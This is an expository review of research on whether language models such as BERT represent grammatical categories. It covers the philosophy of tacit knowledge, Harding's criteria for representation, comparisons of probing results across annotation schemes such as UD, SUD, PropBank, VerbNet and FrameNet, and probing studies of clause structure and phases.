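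Evans did not think that a speaker who has a separate ability for each word believes the axioms. A belief that a berry is poisonous can serve many purposes, such as avoiding the berry or murdering a rival, while a tacit grasp of "a" serves only to speak and understand the language. A model might therefore have the category of subject in Evans's sense without being able to say anything sensible about grammar.

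His test distinguishes a list from a grammar more easily than it distinguishes one grammar from another. The rule for combining words could be an axiom of its own, as above, or each predicate's axiom could include it ("a name followed by F is true if and only if the name refers to something bald"). Both versions predict the same losses in blocks of ten. Their predictions differ only in odd cases, such as a speaker who remembers what every word means but can no longer understand any sentence. Disputes between annotation schemes mostly resemble the harder problem of choosing between grammars, since neither side in an argument over the head of "has pushed" thinks that speakers memorize sentences one by one.

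The philosopher Martin Davies restated the idea in terms of causes in papers of 1987 and 1990. For a set of transitions from input to output that share a pattern, such as the ten sentences with "a", Davies asks whether the system contains a component that "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". If it does, the system has tacit knowledge of the corresponding rule. Learning and damage are still evidence for this structure but no longer define it, so the account also covers a system that was built complete and never damaged.

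For grammatical subjects, the relevant pattern includes verb agreement ("the man waves"), word order in questions ("does the man wave?") and the choice of "he" over "him". Davies's condition requires one component that contributes to all of these. Language models suit such a test better than people do, because a researcher can copy a model, disable a component in one copy and compare the two on thousands of sentences.

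### Do language models have common factors?

Davies doubted that neural networks could qualify. Besides the common factor, he required that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs of one kind share some physical property that triggers the common factor. He thought networks would fail the last condition, because the patterns of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee" need not have any part in common.

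Budding argues that the condition is too strict for current language models. These models give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and similar vectors can trigger the same later processing even if no part of them is identical. This seems reasonable for facts about Paris but is less clear for grammatical categories, because the vector for "man" as a subject may well be closer to the vector for "man" as an object than to the vector for "committee" as a subject. The similarity would have to hold along particular directions in the vector space, which researchers would have to identify.

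The evidence Budding offers also concerns facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) disrupted a model's internal activity until it could no longer complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restored the activity piece by piece and traced the recovery of the right answer to certain modules in the middle layers. When they rewrote one module's weights to place the tower in Rome, the model mostly gave the new answer to paraphrases as well, and most unrelated facts were unaffected. Changing one of Evans's word axioms would similarly change every sentence that depends on it.

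Budding rightly calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show that the model stored the fact in the edited module. The same part of a network also often contributes to several unrelated processes, which would make the boundaries of any common factor less clear.

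A matching experiment on grammatical subjects would change the model's internal activity so that "children" replaced "man" as the subject in one type of sentence. The researcher would then check whether the same change carried over to verbs, questions and pronouns elsewhere, and whether it left everything else unchanged.

Budding also distinguishes two senses of tacit knowledge. An agreement rule that researchers needed special tools to find, but could then describe, would be tacit only in a weak sense. A structure that guides the model's output but that nobody could describe even in principle would be tacit in a stronger sense. The line between the two depends partly on the observer, since a structure with no everyday description may have one in a technical vocabulary. By this standard, a model could have tacit knowledge of language without having any category that a treebank names.

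### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what researchers would have to add to probing to show that a model represents a property. Harding uses "representation" in a sense that is common in the philosophy of cognitive science and stricter than the one machine-learning researchers use. In this sense, a set of vectors represents a property if the vectors carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and a vector can misrepresent the property.

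A successful probe is enough for the information criterion. To test for use, the researcher makes an intervention *a* on the vector *h(s)* that the model computes for a sentence *s*. The intervention has to reduce the information about the property, which Harding defines by the condition

$$H\big(g(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g(h(s))\big)$$

where g is a probe and H is the uncertainty in its answer. If the probe gives "man" a 95% chance of being the subject, its uncertainty is about 0.29 bits. If the intervention brings that down to 50%, the uncertainty rises to a full bit. Should the model's output then get worse, for instance because it no longer prefers "waves" to "wave", the model was using the information.

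The condition has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the model's later layers, because nobody knows how those layers use the vector. An intervention that makes one probe fail may leave intact whatever the later layers rely on. Harding suggests that in practice researchers can train several probes and treat them as a sample.

Probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers after the intervention as before. Harding shows why with the sentence about the man and the children. A researcher tries to erase the information about which nouns are singular, and the model loses its preference for "waves". But the intervention has also damaged the information about sentence structure without the researcher noticing, and that may be why the preference disappeared.

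The criterion of error is included because people often want to explain a model's mistakes. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding's test is to shift the vector until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, hold other properties steady, and see whether the judgment improves. For the subject probe, the useful sentences are those where the model wrongly continues "The man with the children" with "wave". If shifting the vector towards "man" as the subject restores "waves", the model represents subjects but represented the wrong noun as the subject in this case.

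### What the claim could mean

Both accounts assume that "the model represents the subject" is clear enough to test. Tommi Buder-Gröndahl disputed this in "The ambiguity of BERTology", a 2023 article in the journal *Synthese*. ("BERTology" is an informal name for research into how BERT works.) The article distinguishes six possible meanings of "linguistic representation" and finds that none applies straightforwardly to language models.

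The six fall into two families. Philosophers usually identify a representation by its content, or what it is about, as a map is about a town. On that understanding, some vector would represent that "man" is the subject. Many linguists, following Chomsky, instead think of a syntactic tree as describing the speaker's mental state. The corresponding claim would be that the model's own states have the structure of the tree, rather than being about it.

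The claim that a model represents a syntax tree can be trivially true or plainly false, depending on what "represents" means. Buder-Gröndahl uses Hewitt and Manning's structural probe as a case study. If representing a tree requires only that some function can produce the tree from the model's vectors, the claim is trivially true because, as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out, the vectors nearly always identify the sentence. If it requires the vectors to have phrases as parts, as a tree does, the claim is false, and no experiment is needed to show it. In a talk on the same problem, *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl adds that an informative middle ground is harder to find than one might expect.

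Harding's criteria are a serious candidate for that middle ground. A model can fail them, so they do not make the claim trivially true, and they do not require phrases inside vectors. But the researcher still chooses the property to test, usually from an annotation scheme. *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) adds the condition that the labels should capture the model's internal architecture at a high level of abstraction. The paper recommends explaining language models in their own terms, and includes an experiment on trees extracted from BERT without a trained probe. For subjects, this would mean finding out which groupings the model's processing depends on before asking whether "subject" is a good name for one of them.

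### Where the accounts disagree

The two accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same probe score. The table describes four imaginary models in which a probe finds subjects 95% of the time. The verdicts are inferences from the two accounts.

| What happens inside the model | Davies and Budding | Harding |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers ignore the information about subjects | No tacit knowledge of subjects | Information without use, so no representation |
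| One component finds the subject for agreement and an unrelated one finds it for questions | Two narrow rules and no general category | Represents the subject in each task |
| One component serves both purposes | Tacit knowledge of a general category | Represents the subject, if other properties stay steady in the test |
| One component serves both, but no intervention can change the subject without also changing the agent | Probably a general category, with untidy boundaries | Indeterminate between subject and agent |

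A model with separate components for agreement and question formation would not be very strange, because English partly separates these two jobs. In "There are keys on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", but in "Are there keys on the table?", "there" changes places with the verb. UD labels "keys" as the subject and gives "there" a separate label. Such a model might handle these sentences very well, and a probe trained on UD labels would still identify a single category of subject.

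Harding accepts that when two properties are so closely correlated that a researcher cannot change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the vectors represent. This matters for the choice of annotation scheme. Agents and subjects coincide in most English sentences, though not in passives such as "John was pushed", where "John" is the subject but not the agent. In "Mary has pushed John", UD links "Mary" to "pushed", while SUD links it to "has". These two links are even more closely correlated than agents and subjects, since one hardly ever occurs without the other.

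Evans's approach might help here. If damaging one component disrupted the agreement between "Mary" and "has" but not the model's ability to identify who pushed whom, the model would have two separable links, and each scheme would describe one of them.

### Is usefulness enough?

An instrumentalist would regard much of this as unnecessary. On this view, a category is justified if it helps to predict what the model does, whatever happens inside it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a related view of beliefs, on which it makes sense to attribute them to a system when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. By this standard, "subject" can be justified by showing that it predicts verb agreement better than simpler rules do. If a model writes "the keys to the cabinet are", the rule that verbs agree with the nearest noun fails. If it also writes "in the garden the dogs bark", the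 rule that they agree with the first noun fails as well. The rule that verbs agree with the subject predicts the correct form in both sentences.

Harding partly concedes this view. She holds that representation comes in degrees and that the threshold for applying the word should depend on what one wants to explain. She also allows that talk of representation might be wholly misleading if the only true explanations of a model described either its calculations on vectors or its inputs and outputs, with nothing in between. An instrumentalist could still use the term "subject" in that case.

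Instrumentalism's weakness is that it brings back Quine's problem. UD and SUD both predict that "has" will agree with "Mary", so both are justified, and there is no reason to prefer one as a description of the model. This is acceptable for predicting the model's next word, but not for predicting how the model will respond to new kinds of sentence, or to an edit, because a memorized list and a general rule can agree on every familiar case and differ on the rest. An instrumentalist can require a good category to predict behaviour in those situations too. Each such requirement makes the test more like the ones that Evans and Davies proposed.

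A probe score alone does not meet even the instrumentalist's standard, because it measures how well the probe predicts an annotator's labels. To meet that standard, a researcher would have to show that the probe's answers help predict the model's own words, and the model's errors would be the best place to look. When the model continues "The man with the children" with "wave", the probe should tend to label "children" as the subject, even though the correct label in the treebank would be "man".

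## Do results change when the annotation scheme changes?

Researchers can directly test how much a probing result depends on its annotation scheme by changing only the labels and keeping the language model, the sentences and the design of the probe the same. Two 2020 studies did this. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar et al., 2020) compared UD with SUD, the variant that makes function words the heads, in 13 languages, and the scores changed with the scheme. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three schemes for semantic roles in English and German. Changing the scheme made little difference to the English scores but changed which layers of the model the probes relied on.

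Both studies are now dated, since the first tested only BERT and ELMo, and the second only BERT. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either on newer models. Researchers still use structural probes. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained them on 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but used only UD trees.

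### Two trees for every sentence

Kulmizev and colleagues used UD treebanks in languages as different as Arabic, Finnish and Japanese, along with SUD conversions of them, so every sentence had two trees. Because the conversion follows rules, a representation with enough information for one tree has nearly enough for the other, so the experiment compared how easily a probe could read each tree. They probed multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and a separate ELMo model for each language.

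Kulmizev and colleagues used Hewitt and Manning's two probes, one that predicts the distance between words in the tree and one that predicts each word's depth. They combined the two to build directed trees. The word with the smallest predicted depth became the root, and in any pair of words, only the one with the smaller predicted depth could be the head. An algorithm then chose the tree with the smallest total distance. The resulting trees had direction, so the researchers could report the unlabeled attachment score (UAS) instead of its undirected variant.

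BERT's scores reached 79 in some languages, while ELMo's best was 65, for Hindi. Averaged over the 13 languages, UD trees were easier to read than SUD trees from BERT's third layer upwards. The advantage was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points for a weighted average of all the layers. In Italian and Japanese, it exceeded 10 points in the middle layers. SUD trees were easier to read in Basque and Turkish, and to a lesser extent in Finnish, but mostly in BERT's first four and last two layers. In layers 7 and 8, where the probes were most accurate, this advantage shrank or almost disappeared. When Kulmizev and colleagues cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest one, the gap between UD and SUD was nearly the same, so treebank size does not explain it.

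### Tall trees and flat trees

UD and SUD trees differ systematically in shape. A tree's height is the number of links on the longest path down from the root. In the UD tree for "Mary has pushed John at school", "at" depends on "school", which depends on "pushed", so the height is 2. The longest path in the SUD tree runs from "has" through "pushed" and "at" to "school", so the height is 3. Every preposition or auxiliary that becomes a head can add a level, so the difference is largest in languages with many separate function words. The table gives average heights for some of the languages. "Adpositions" covers prepositions and their equivalents that follow the noun.

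| Language | Adpositions (share of words) | Height in UD | Height in SUD | Easier for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD, by more than 10 points |
| Italian | 14% | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD, by more than 10 points |
| Chinese | 5% | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD |
| Korean | 2% | 3.86 | 4.07 | no clear difference |
| Finnish | 2% | 3.42 | 4.22 | no clear difference overall |
| Turkish | 3% | 3.01 | 3.37 | no clear difference overall |
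| Basque | 2% | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |

Across the 13 languages, UD's advantage in probe scores correlated at 0.82 with the extra height of the SUD trees. Squaring that correlation suggests that height could account for about two thirds of the variation in UD's advantage between languages. The probes did equally well on both schemes for sentences of up to ten words, but SUD scores fell faster as sentences got longer.

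The correlation does not prove that tree height causes the gap. Where a language has few function words, the two schemes give nearly the same trees, so the gap would be small whatever its cause. If BERT connected content words more directly than function words, UD's advantage would also be largest in Japanese and smallest in Korean.

Evidence that involves no language model also gives reason to suspect that the shape of the trees affects results. *Who is the root in a syntactic dependency structure?* (2025) tests scores that predict a tree's root from how central each word is in the tree. These scores also tend to do better on UD trees than on SUD trees.

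How a structural probe learns offers another reason. Squared distances can in principle reproduce a tree of any height. If every link has a length of 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Real vectors only approximate this arrangement, so reducing the error on some pairs of words increases it on others. Training penalizes errors on every pair, but the attachment score depends on finding the pairs that are adjacent in the tree. In the UD tree for Mary and John, the distances run from 1 to 3 and add up to 28 over the 15 pairs. In the SUD tree, they run from 1 to 4 and add up to 31. The difference is small here, but in Japanese the SUD trees are almost twice as tall as the UD trees. A probe for a tall tree may therefore use more of its limited capacity on long distances, which contribute little to the score.

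### Are SUD trees simply harder to learn?

Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether SUD trees are harder to predict by any method. They trained full parsers on both schemes, starting from BERT and updating its weights during training. The average UAS was 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD. When relation labels also had to be correct, SUD scored slightly higher, at 86.8 against 86.5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Such a parser compares possible heads for each word and does not estimate how far "Mary" is from "school", which means long distances cannot reduce its accuracy.

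Other work on parsers does not show a general penalty for SUD. In *Comparing Learnability of Two Dependency Schemes*, Tuora, Przepiórkowski and Leczkowski (2021) trained five parsers, none of them based on BERT, on 21 treebanks in both UD and SUD versions. Of 210 comparisons, 58 showed a significant difference, and 46 of those favoured SUD. SUD trees were deeper in every treebank, but the extra depth did not correlate significantly with the difference in scores. SUD also has fewer relation labels (25 against 36 in one English treebank, after the simplification used for scoring), which may have made its trees easier to learn regardless of how it chooses heads. However, *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (2025), which first appeared at a workshop in 2017, reports mostly better scores for UD with a different parser.

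The parser results make it likely that BERT has the information needed to build SUD trees. They are weaker evidence of how BERT organizes that information before parser training, because the training can reorganize it.

### One distance, two training goals

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, isolated the effect of the training goal. They compared the structural probe with a simple parser that had exactly the same adjustable part, a single matrix for measuring distances between word vectors. Only the goal of the training was different. The probe had to match all the distances in the treebank tree, while the parser only had to make the right tree the shortest one. For a sentence with treebank tree t, the parser's training minimizes

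$$\ell = \sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(w_i,w_j)\; -\; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

The first sum is the total predicted length of the links in the treebank tree. The second is the total for the shortest tree t' that connects all the words. The difference is zero when no other tree is shorter than the treebank's. For that, the matrix only needs to place linked words near each other and all other pairs far apart. It doesn't need to place words that are four links apart in the treebank tree farther from each other than words that are two links apart.

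Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and a parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using UD treebanks in nine languages, and scored them on Hewitt and Manning's two measures. The parser recovered a higher percentage of links in seven languages, by 11.1 points in English. In all nine languages, the structural probe had a higher rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words, which means each method did better on the measure closest to its training goal.

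Rank correlation can be slightly higher for UD than for SUD even when a parser makes no mistakes on either. In "Mary has pushed John at school", a parser that perfectly separated directly linked word pairs from all other pairs would recover 100% of the links under both schemes. Its rank correlation would be only 0.88 for the UD tree, because it treats distances of 2 and 3 as equal, and 0.86 for the SUD tree, which also has a distance of 4.

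Much of the disagreement disappeared when Hall Maudslay and colleagues turned each set of predicted distances into a tree and counted the links between each pair of words. The average difference in rank correlation fell to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommend using the percentage of correct links, which researchers understand better, and ask anyone who proposes a new measure to justify it.

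Their study did not include SUD, but its training goal of predicting whether words are near or far apart in the tree could be used to repeat Kulmizev and colleagues' comparison of UD and SUD. This would be a good test of the tree-shape explanation. If UD's advantage vanished, the structural probe's difficulty with tall trees would be the likely cause of the original advantage. If the advantage remained, that would be better evidence that links between content words stand out in BERT's vectors.

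### Does the preference belong to BERT?

One result in the original study is hard to explain by height alone. In the example sentence, "at school" could attach to "pushed" or to "John". This ambiguity affects the link for "at" in SUD, where "school" attaches to the preposition beside it, and the link for "school" in UD, where "at" attaches to the noun beside it. One would therefore expect the SUD probe to do worse on prepositions and the UD probe to do worse on nouns. The SUD probe did much worse on prepositions, but the UD probe was no worse on nouns. This suggests that a probe can find the verb more easily from BERT's vector for a noun than from its vector for a preposition. Nouns are also deeper in SUD trees, so height may have contributed here too.

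In *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, Jian and Reddy (2022) obtained the opposite ranking without training a probe. They used BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of the other words. They averaged these weights over variants of a sentence with one word changed, such as "figured" for "thought", and then connected the words into a tree by the strongest weights. For an English version of BERT, the trees contained 59.0% of the links in SUD but only 46.4% of those in UD. English was not among the exceptions that Kulmizev and colleagues found. Jian and Reddy suggest that the two methods may recover different kinds of linguistic information.

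Their method could be biased toward SUD because SUD links are slightly shorter than UD links (an average of 2.94 words against 3.13 in the English treebank that Kulmizev and colleagues used). If attention weights tend to be strongest between nearby words, trees built from those weights will match SUD better for that reason alone.

Given these conflicting rankings, the 4-point advantage is best treated as a fact about BERT and the structural probe together. Kulmizev and Nivre read it similarly a year later, when they called the experiment a "cautionary tale" and attributed the results to a combination of tree height, the probe, word structure and the way treebanks divide text into units. The Korean treebank, for example, keeps many function words in the same unit as their content words, so its UD and SUD trees differ little.

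### Buying and selling in three schemes

The schemes that Kuznetsov and Gurevych compared differ in what they classify, not in how they draw a tree. PropBank gives the participants in an event numbered labels. VerbNet groups verbs into classes by the sentence patterns they allow, and one class includes "earn", "fetch" and "gain". It uses about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Beneficiary, defined the same way for all verbs. FrameNet starts from types of situation, called frames, and gives each frame its own roles. Its frame for buying has a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

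The table shows how the three schemes would label the people in two sentences about the same sale.

| Participant | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary in "Mary bought a book from John" | Arg0 | Agent | Buyer |
| John in the same sentence | Arg2 | Source | Seller |
| John in "John sold a book to Mary" | Arg0 | Agent | Seller |
| Mary in the same sentence | Arg2 | Recipient | Buyer |

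In PropBank, the subject of both "bought" and "sold" is Arg0, so a probe could label it correctly from the grammar without knowing which verb it was. In FrameNet, the subject of "bought" is the Buyer and the subject of "sold" is the Seller, so a probe has to distinguish the two verbs. VerbNet falls between the two. It labels both subjects Agent, but labels the subject of "saw" Experiencer.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych used English and German texts in which the same participants had labels from all three schemes, so differences in subject matter or style could not explain differences between the results. The English data had about 23,900 labeled participants and the German data about 5,500. The model was multilingual BERT, and the probe was a simpler version of Tenney and colleagues' edge probe, with no hidden layer. It predicted a participant's role from the vectors for that participant and the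 predicate (here, the verb).

| Scheme | English roles | English accuracy | German roles | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 0.96 | 10 | 0.71 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 0.94 | 29 | 0.73 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 0.92 | 300 | 0.59 |

The English accuracies are close, considering that one probe had 5 possible labels and another had 189. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the lower German scores to the small amount of training data.

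### Which layers the probes drew on

The probes did not work on a single layer of BERT. Each one learned a mixture of all the layers, which Kuznetsov and Gurevych then examined. If e with index l is a word's vector at layer l, the probe receives the combination

$$\bar{e} = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{m} s_l\, e^{l}, \qquad s_l = \frac{\exp(a_l)}{\sum_{k=0}^{m} \exp(a_k)}$$

Training adjusts the numbers a, one for each layer, and an overall scale γ. The second formula turns the numbers a into positive shares that add up to 1, called the layer mixing weights. For example, with three layers and values of 0, 1 and 2, the shares would be 9%, 24% and 67%, so the probe would draw mainly on the third layer. Kuznetsov and Gurevych let the probe learn separate weights for the predicate and the participant to see whether it needed different information from the two words.

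The choice of scheme made little difference for the participant. All three probes drew mostly on the layers that a probe for dependency relations also used. For the predicate, the English results differed by scheme. The PropBank probe again used those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes drew more on the lower layers that probes used to identify the word itself or its dictionary form. The VerbNet probe also put weight on deeper layers associated with syntax, which fits VerbNet's practice of classifying verbs by their sentence patterns.

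Kuznetsov and Gurevych made these comparisons less dependent on visual inspection by using simpler tasks, which they called anchor tasks, as reference points. They trained probes to predict a word, its dictionary form, its part of speech or its dependency relation, and measured how much the layer shares for each role probe differed from those for each anchor task.

The sentences about the book help explain this result. The FrameNet probe needs information about the verb, and word identity is easiest to recover from BERT's lower layers. Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that these layers also implicitly encode the sense of the predicate. The layer weights alone do not establish this, because the probe could have identified each verb from the lower layers and memorized which roles occur with it. The grouping of verbs into frames would then have come entirely from the labels. A control task in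 the style of Hewitt and Liang could distinguish the two explanations by assigning verbs to invented frames at random. If BERT's vectors already group verbs by meaning, the real frames should be easier to learn than the invented ones.

### The odd case of German PropBank

The German PropBank labels are numbers rather than names, like the English ones, but with the German labels the probe's weights for the predicate unexpectedly resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Kuznetsov and Gurevych traced this to the history of the data. Annotators first labeled the German texts with FrameNet roles, in a collection called SALSA, and other researchers later converted those labels semi-automatically to PropBank's numbers for a 2009 competition. While a number in the English data is meant to have a similar meaning across verbs, a number in the German data is consistent only within a frame, so knowing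 the verb's frame helps to predict it.

This explanation is plausible but not proven, since the German data differ from the English in other ways, including size. The German result makes it less likely that the English difference came only from the number of labels. German PropBank has 10 roles, compared with 189 in the English FrameNet data, yet the two probes drew on similar layers.

This result also calls for caution when comparing languages. Someone who had tested only PropBank could easily have concluded that multilingual BERT processes German verbs differently from English ones. The more likely cause of the different results was that the two sets of annotations shared a name and a numbering system but followed different rules.

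### Roles as lists of properties

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also used English data to test semantic proto-roles, which replace a single role with a list of properties. They trained a separate probe for each of 11 properties, such as whether a participant acted on purpose, was destroyed or changed location. Annotators had rated each property on a scale, so the probes predicted a number rather than a label. The probes predicted some properties with fairly small errors, even though they were simple and there was little data. Kuznetsov and Gurevych present this as evidence that BERT encodes such information, contrary to earlier reports.

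The layer weights varied by property. On the participant's side, the probes drew on the same layers for several properties as for the ordinary roles and dependency relations. Most of these properties are typical of agents, which usually appear as subjects, so a probe could have predicted them partly by recognizing subjects. Testing each property separately revealed this overlap, which an average over all 11 would have hidden.

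### What changing the scheme can settle

Comparisons of this kind are most useful for finding out which conclusions hold when the labels change. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026), a study of how languages keep related words close together, uses UD and SUD this way, accepting a difference between function words and content words only if it holds under both conventions. By the same standard, one of the more robust results of the 2020 experiments is that the role probes drew on BERT's syntactic layers for the participant, since this held for all three schemes. The finding that PropBank roles also depend on those layers for the predicate did not hold for VerbNet, FrameNet or even the German version of PropBank.

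Such a comparison is much harder to use for choosing the scheme that best describes the model, because the scores depend on the height of the trees, the number of labels and the probe's training objective as well as on how well each scheme fits the vectors. Researchers can control some of these factors, for instance by comparing UD and SUD only on sentences where both trees have the same height, or by giving both schemes the same set of labels. Agreement between several types of probe would also help, but so far the methods applied to BERT have disagreed.

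## What do scheme-trained probes miss or mix together?

Comparing UD with SUD shows only how well a model's representations fit two existing annotation schemes. The representations may also encode distinctions that neither scheme contains, and a probe trained on either scheme has no labels for them. A probe can also find the correct tree partly by using information other than sentence structure, such as word meaning.

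### Two sentences with one tree

"They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have identical dependency trees, but the two verbs relate to "they" differently. "They" are the people who want something in the second sentence, but "seemed" gives "they" no such role, and the first sentence means roughly "it seemed that they annoyed him". This is why English speakers can say "There seemed to be a problem" but not "There wanted to be a problem". Generative grammar, the tradition that Chomsky founded, accounts for such contrasts with larger trees that include silent positions. On a common analysis, "wanted" combines with a full clause, while "seemed" combines with a smaller one that lacks the top layer.

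Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used this limitation of dependency trees as a test. Kennedy trained structural probes on ordinary dependency trees for eight models, including BERT, GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, and applied them to 33,120 sentences with six verbs like "seem" and six like "want". In a dependency tree, the path from "they" to "annoy" has two links in both kinds of sentence, but the probes' predicted distance averaged 1.82 with verbs like "seem" and 2.04 with verbs like "want". One would expect this difference if the larger clause after verbs like "want" increased the distance. The predicted distance from "annoy" to "him", which the main verb should not affect, averaged 1.50 in both.

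The word "to" belongs to the embedded clause, so it should also have been farther from "they" after "wanted", but only two of the eight models showed a significant difference. Kennedy considers whether the models might have built an "alien structure" with "to" in the main clause, but resists the idea because no known theory proposes one. That is a weak reason when the question is whether a model's structures match those of linguists. Kennedy also suggests that vectors for words with little meaning of their own encode structure differently, which researchers could test on other function words. Kennedy accepts that the longer distances may reflect the extra role that "wanted" gives its subject rather than the size of the clause.

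### Three kinds of embedded clause

Chen and Chin applied the same idea to their 13 newer models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained a probe for each layer on UD distances from English web text, then used these probes, without further training, on 1,000 sets of three questions. The questions in each set differed only in the main verb and the form of the embedded clause. The table shows one set and the results for the distance between the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb ("eat" or "ate").

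| Question | Embedded clause | Change in subject–verb distance |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | bare | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | infinitival | 0.08 to 0.31 longer |
| What did she think he ate? | finite (with a tensed verb) | 0.10 to 0.29 shorter |

The ranges cover the 13 models, with each model represented by its median over the layers that showed a significant effect. Chen and Chin estimated the changes by fitting an equation for each layer:

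$$d = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{fin}}F + \beta_{\text{inf}}I + \varepsilon$$

Here d is the probe's distance for one sentence, F is 1 if the clause is finite and 0 otherwise, I is 1 if it is infinitival and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining error. β₀ is therefore the average distance in bare clauses, about 2 to 3, and the other two coefficients are the average changes from it. An automatic parser linked the subject directly to its verb in all three questions of nearly every set, so a probe that measured only UD distance should have found changes close to zero. Instead, every model had a negative coefficient for finite clauses and a positive one for infinitival clauses, each at most of its layers.

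Chen and Chin also measured the distance from "what" to the embedded subject. It was greatest for finite clauses in all 13 models. Word order cannot explain this, because the same number of words separates "what" from the embedded subject in all three questions.

### What phases are

Chen and Chin interpret these results with the theory of phases, which belongs to Minimalism, the current version of Chomsky's program. In this theory, speakers' grammar builds a sentence in stages, starting from the most deeply embedded part. A phase is a stretch of structure that the grammar completes and then closes, so that later steps can reach only its outer edge. The two kinds of phase in English are the verb phrase, together with the position that introduces the agent, and the full clause, including the slot for a word like "that".

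In "What did she think he ate?", "what" starts as the object of "ate" and moves to the front. Since closed phases are inaccessible, it has to stop at the edge of each phase. In Chen and Chin's analysis, it crosses three phase boundaries in the finite question, two in the infinitival one and one in the bare one. More boundaries should mean a greater distance between "what" and the embedded subject. The finite questions fit this prediction well, but the infinitival ones fit less well, since the distance grew in only 10 of the 13 models.

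Phase theory describes which steps a grammar allows and has no implications for distances between vectors, so the explanation for "him" and "eat" needs another assumption. Chen and Chin propose that words inside the same completed phase are closer together, which they call phase-internal cohesion. In the infinitival clause, a phase boundary between the subject and the verb increases the distance between them. The finite clause has that boundary too, but a further phase encloses both words and brings them closer together.

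The theory doesn't determine which of these two forces is stronger. Chen and Chin infer from the shorter distance that the pull outweighs the push, but a longer distance would have been just as compatible with both forces. The theory does predict that the distance should be shorter in finite clauses than in infinitival ones. The comparison with the baseline also depends on whether bare clauses such as "him eat" contain a phase, and linguists disagree about this.

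### Keeping the main verb the same

The three questions have different main verbs, so the verbs' meanings might have caused the differences. Chen and Chin therefore repeated the test with "expect" in both longer clause types, as in "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitival distance was again greater in all 13 models, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39.

This control supports the contrast between finite and infinitival clauses but weakens the claim about opposite signs. "Expect" cannot introduce a bare clause, so the baseline still used other verbs. Compared with that baseline, the finite distance was slightly longer in four models and almost unchanged in two others. Chen and Chin suggest that "expect" is a less typical verb for introducing a finite clause. If so, the shorter distance depends partly on the main verb.

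### Swapping one vector

Chen and Chin then intervened on the models. At an early layer, they replaced the vector for "expect" in "What did she expect him to eat?" with the vector for "think" from the matching finite question. They let the model compute its later layers as usual and used the probes to measure the distances again. If the models represent phases, the swap should move "what" farther from "him" and bring "him" closer to "eat". The reverse swap, which puts "expect" into the finite question, should have the opposite effects.

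All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, inserting "think" raised the distance from "what" to "him" by 0.22 and lowered the distance from "him" to "eat" by 0.37. Swapping in another verb of the same class, such as "believe" for "think", usually changed the distances by less than 0.1. Eight is more than chance would explain. If the direction of each change were random, we would expect all four to match the predictions in fewer than one model, or in about three if the two swaps always mirrored each other.

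In two of the five failures, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from "what" moved the wrong way in both swaps. In the other three, "him" and "eat" moved farther apart when they should have moved closer. For one of these, Qwen3-4B, Chen and Chin suspect that the original effect came from surface features such as clause length. They have no general explanation for why some models depart from the pattern. Their count is fairly generous, because it uses the largest significant change within a window of about three layers.

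### Is it phases?

The swap is the best evidence in the study because the words of the sentence stay the same. It shows that the model's vector for the main verb affects how later layers arrange the embedded subject and verb. But "think" and "expect" combine with different kinds of clause in every theory of grammar, so the result is not evidence for phases in particular.

The word "to" may instead explain much of the longer infinitival distance, because it separates "him" from "eat" only in the infinitival question. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that structural probes are biased towards linking nearby words. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large on sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". When the subject and verb were three words apart, the share of correct links fell by about 40 percentage points.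 However, "to" cannot explain the shorter finite distance.

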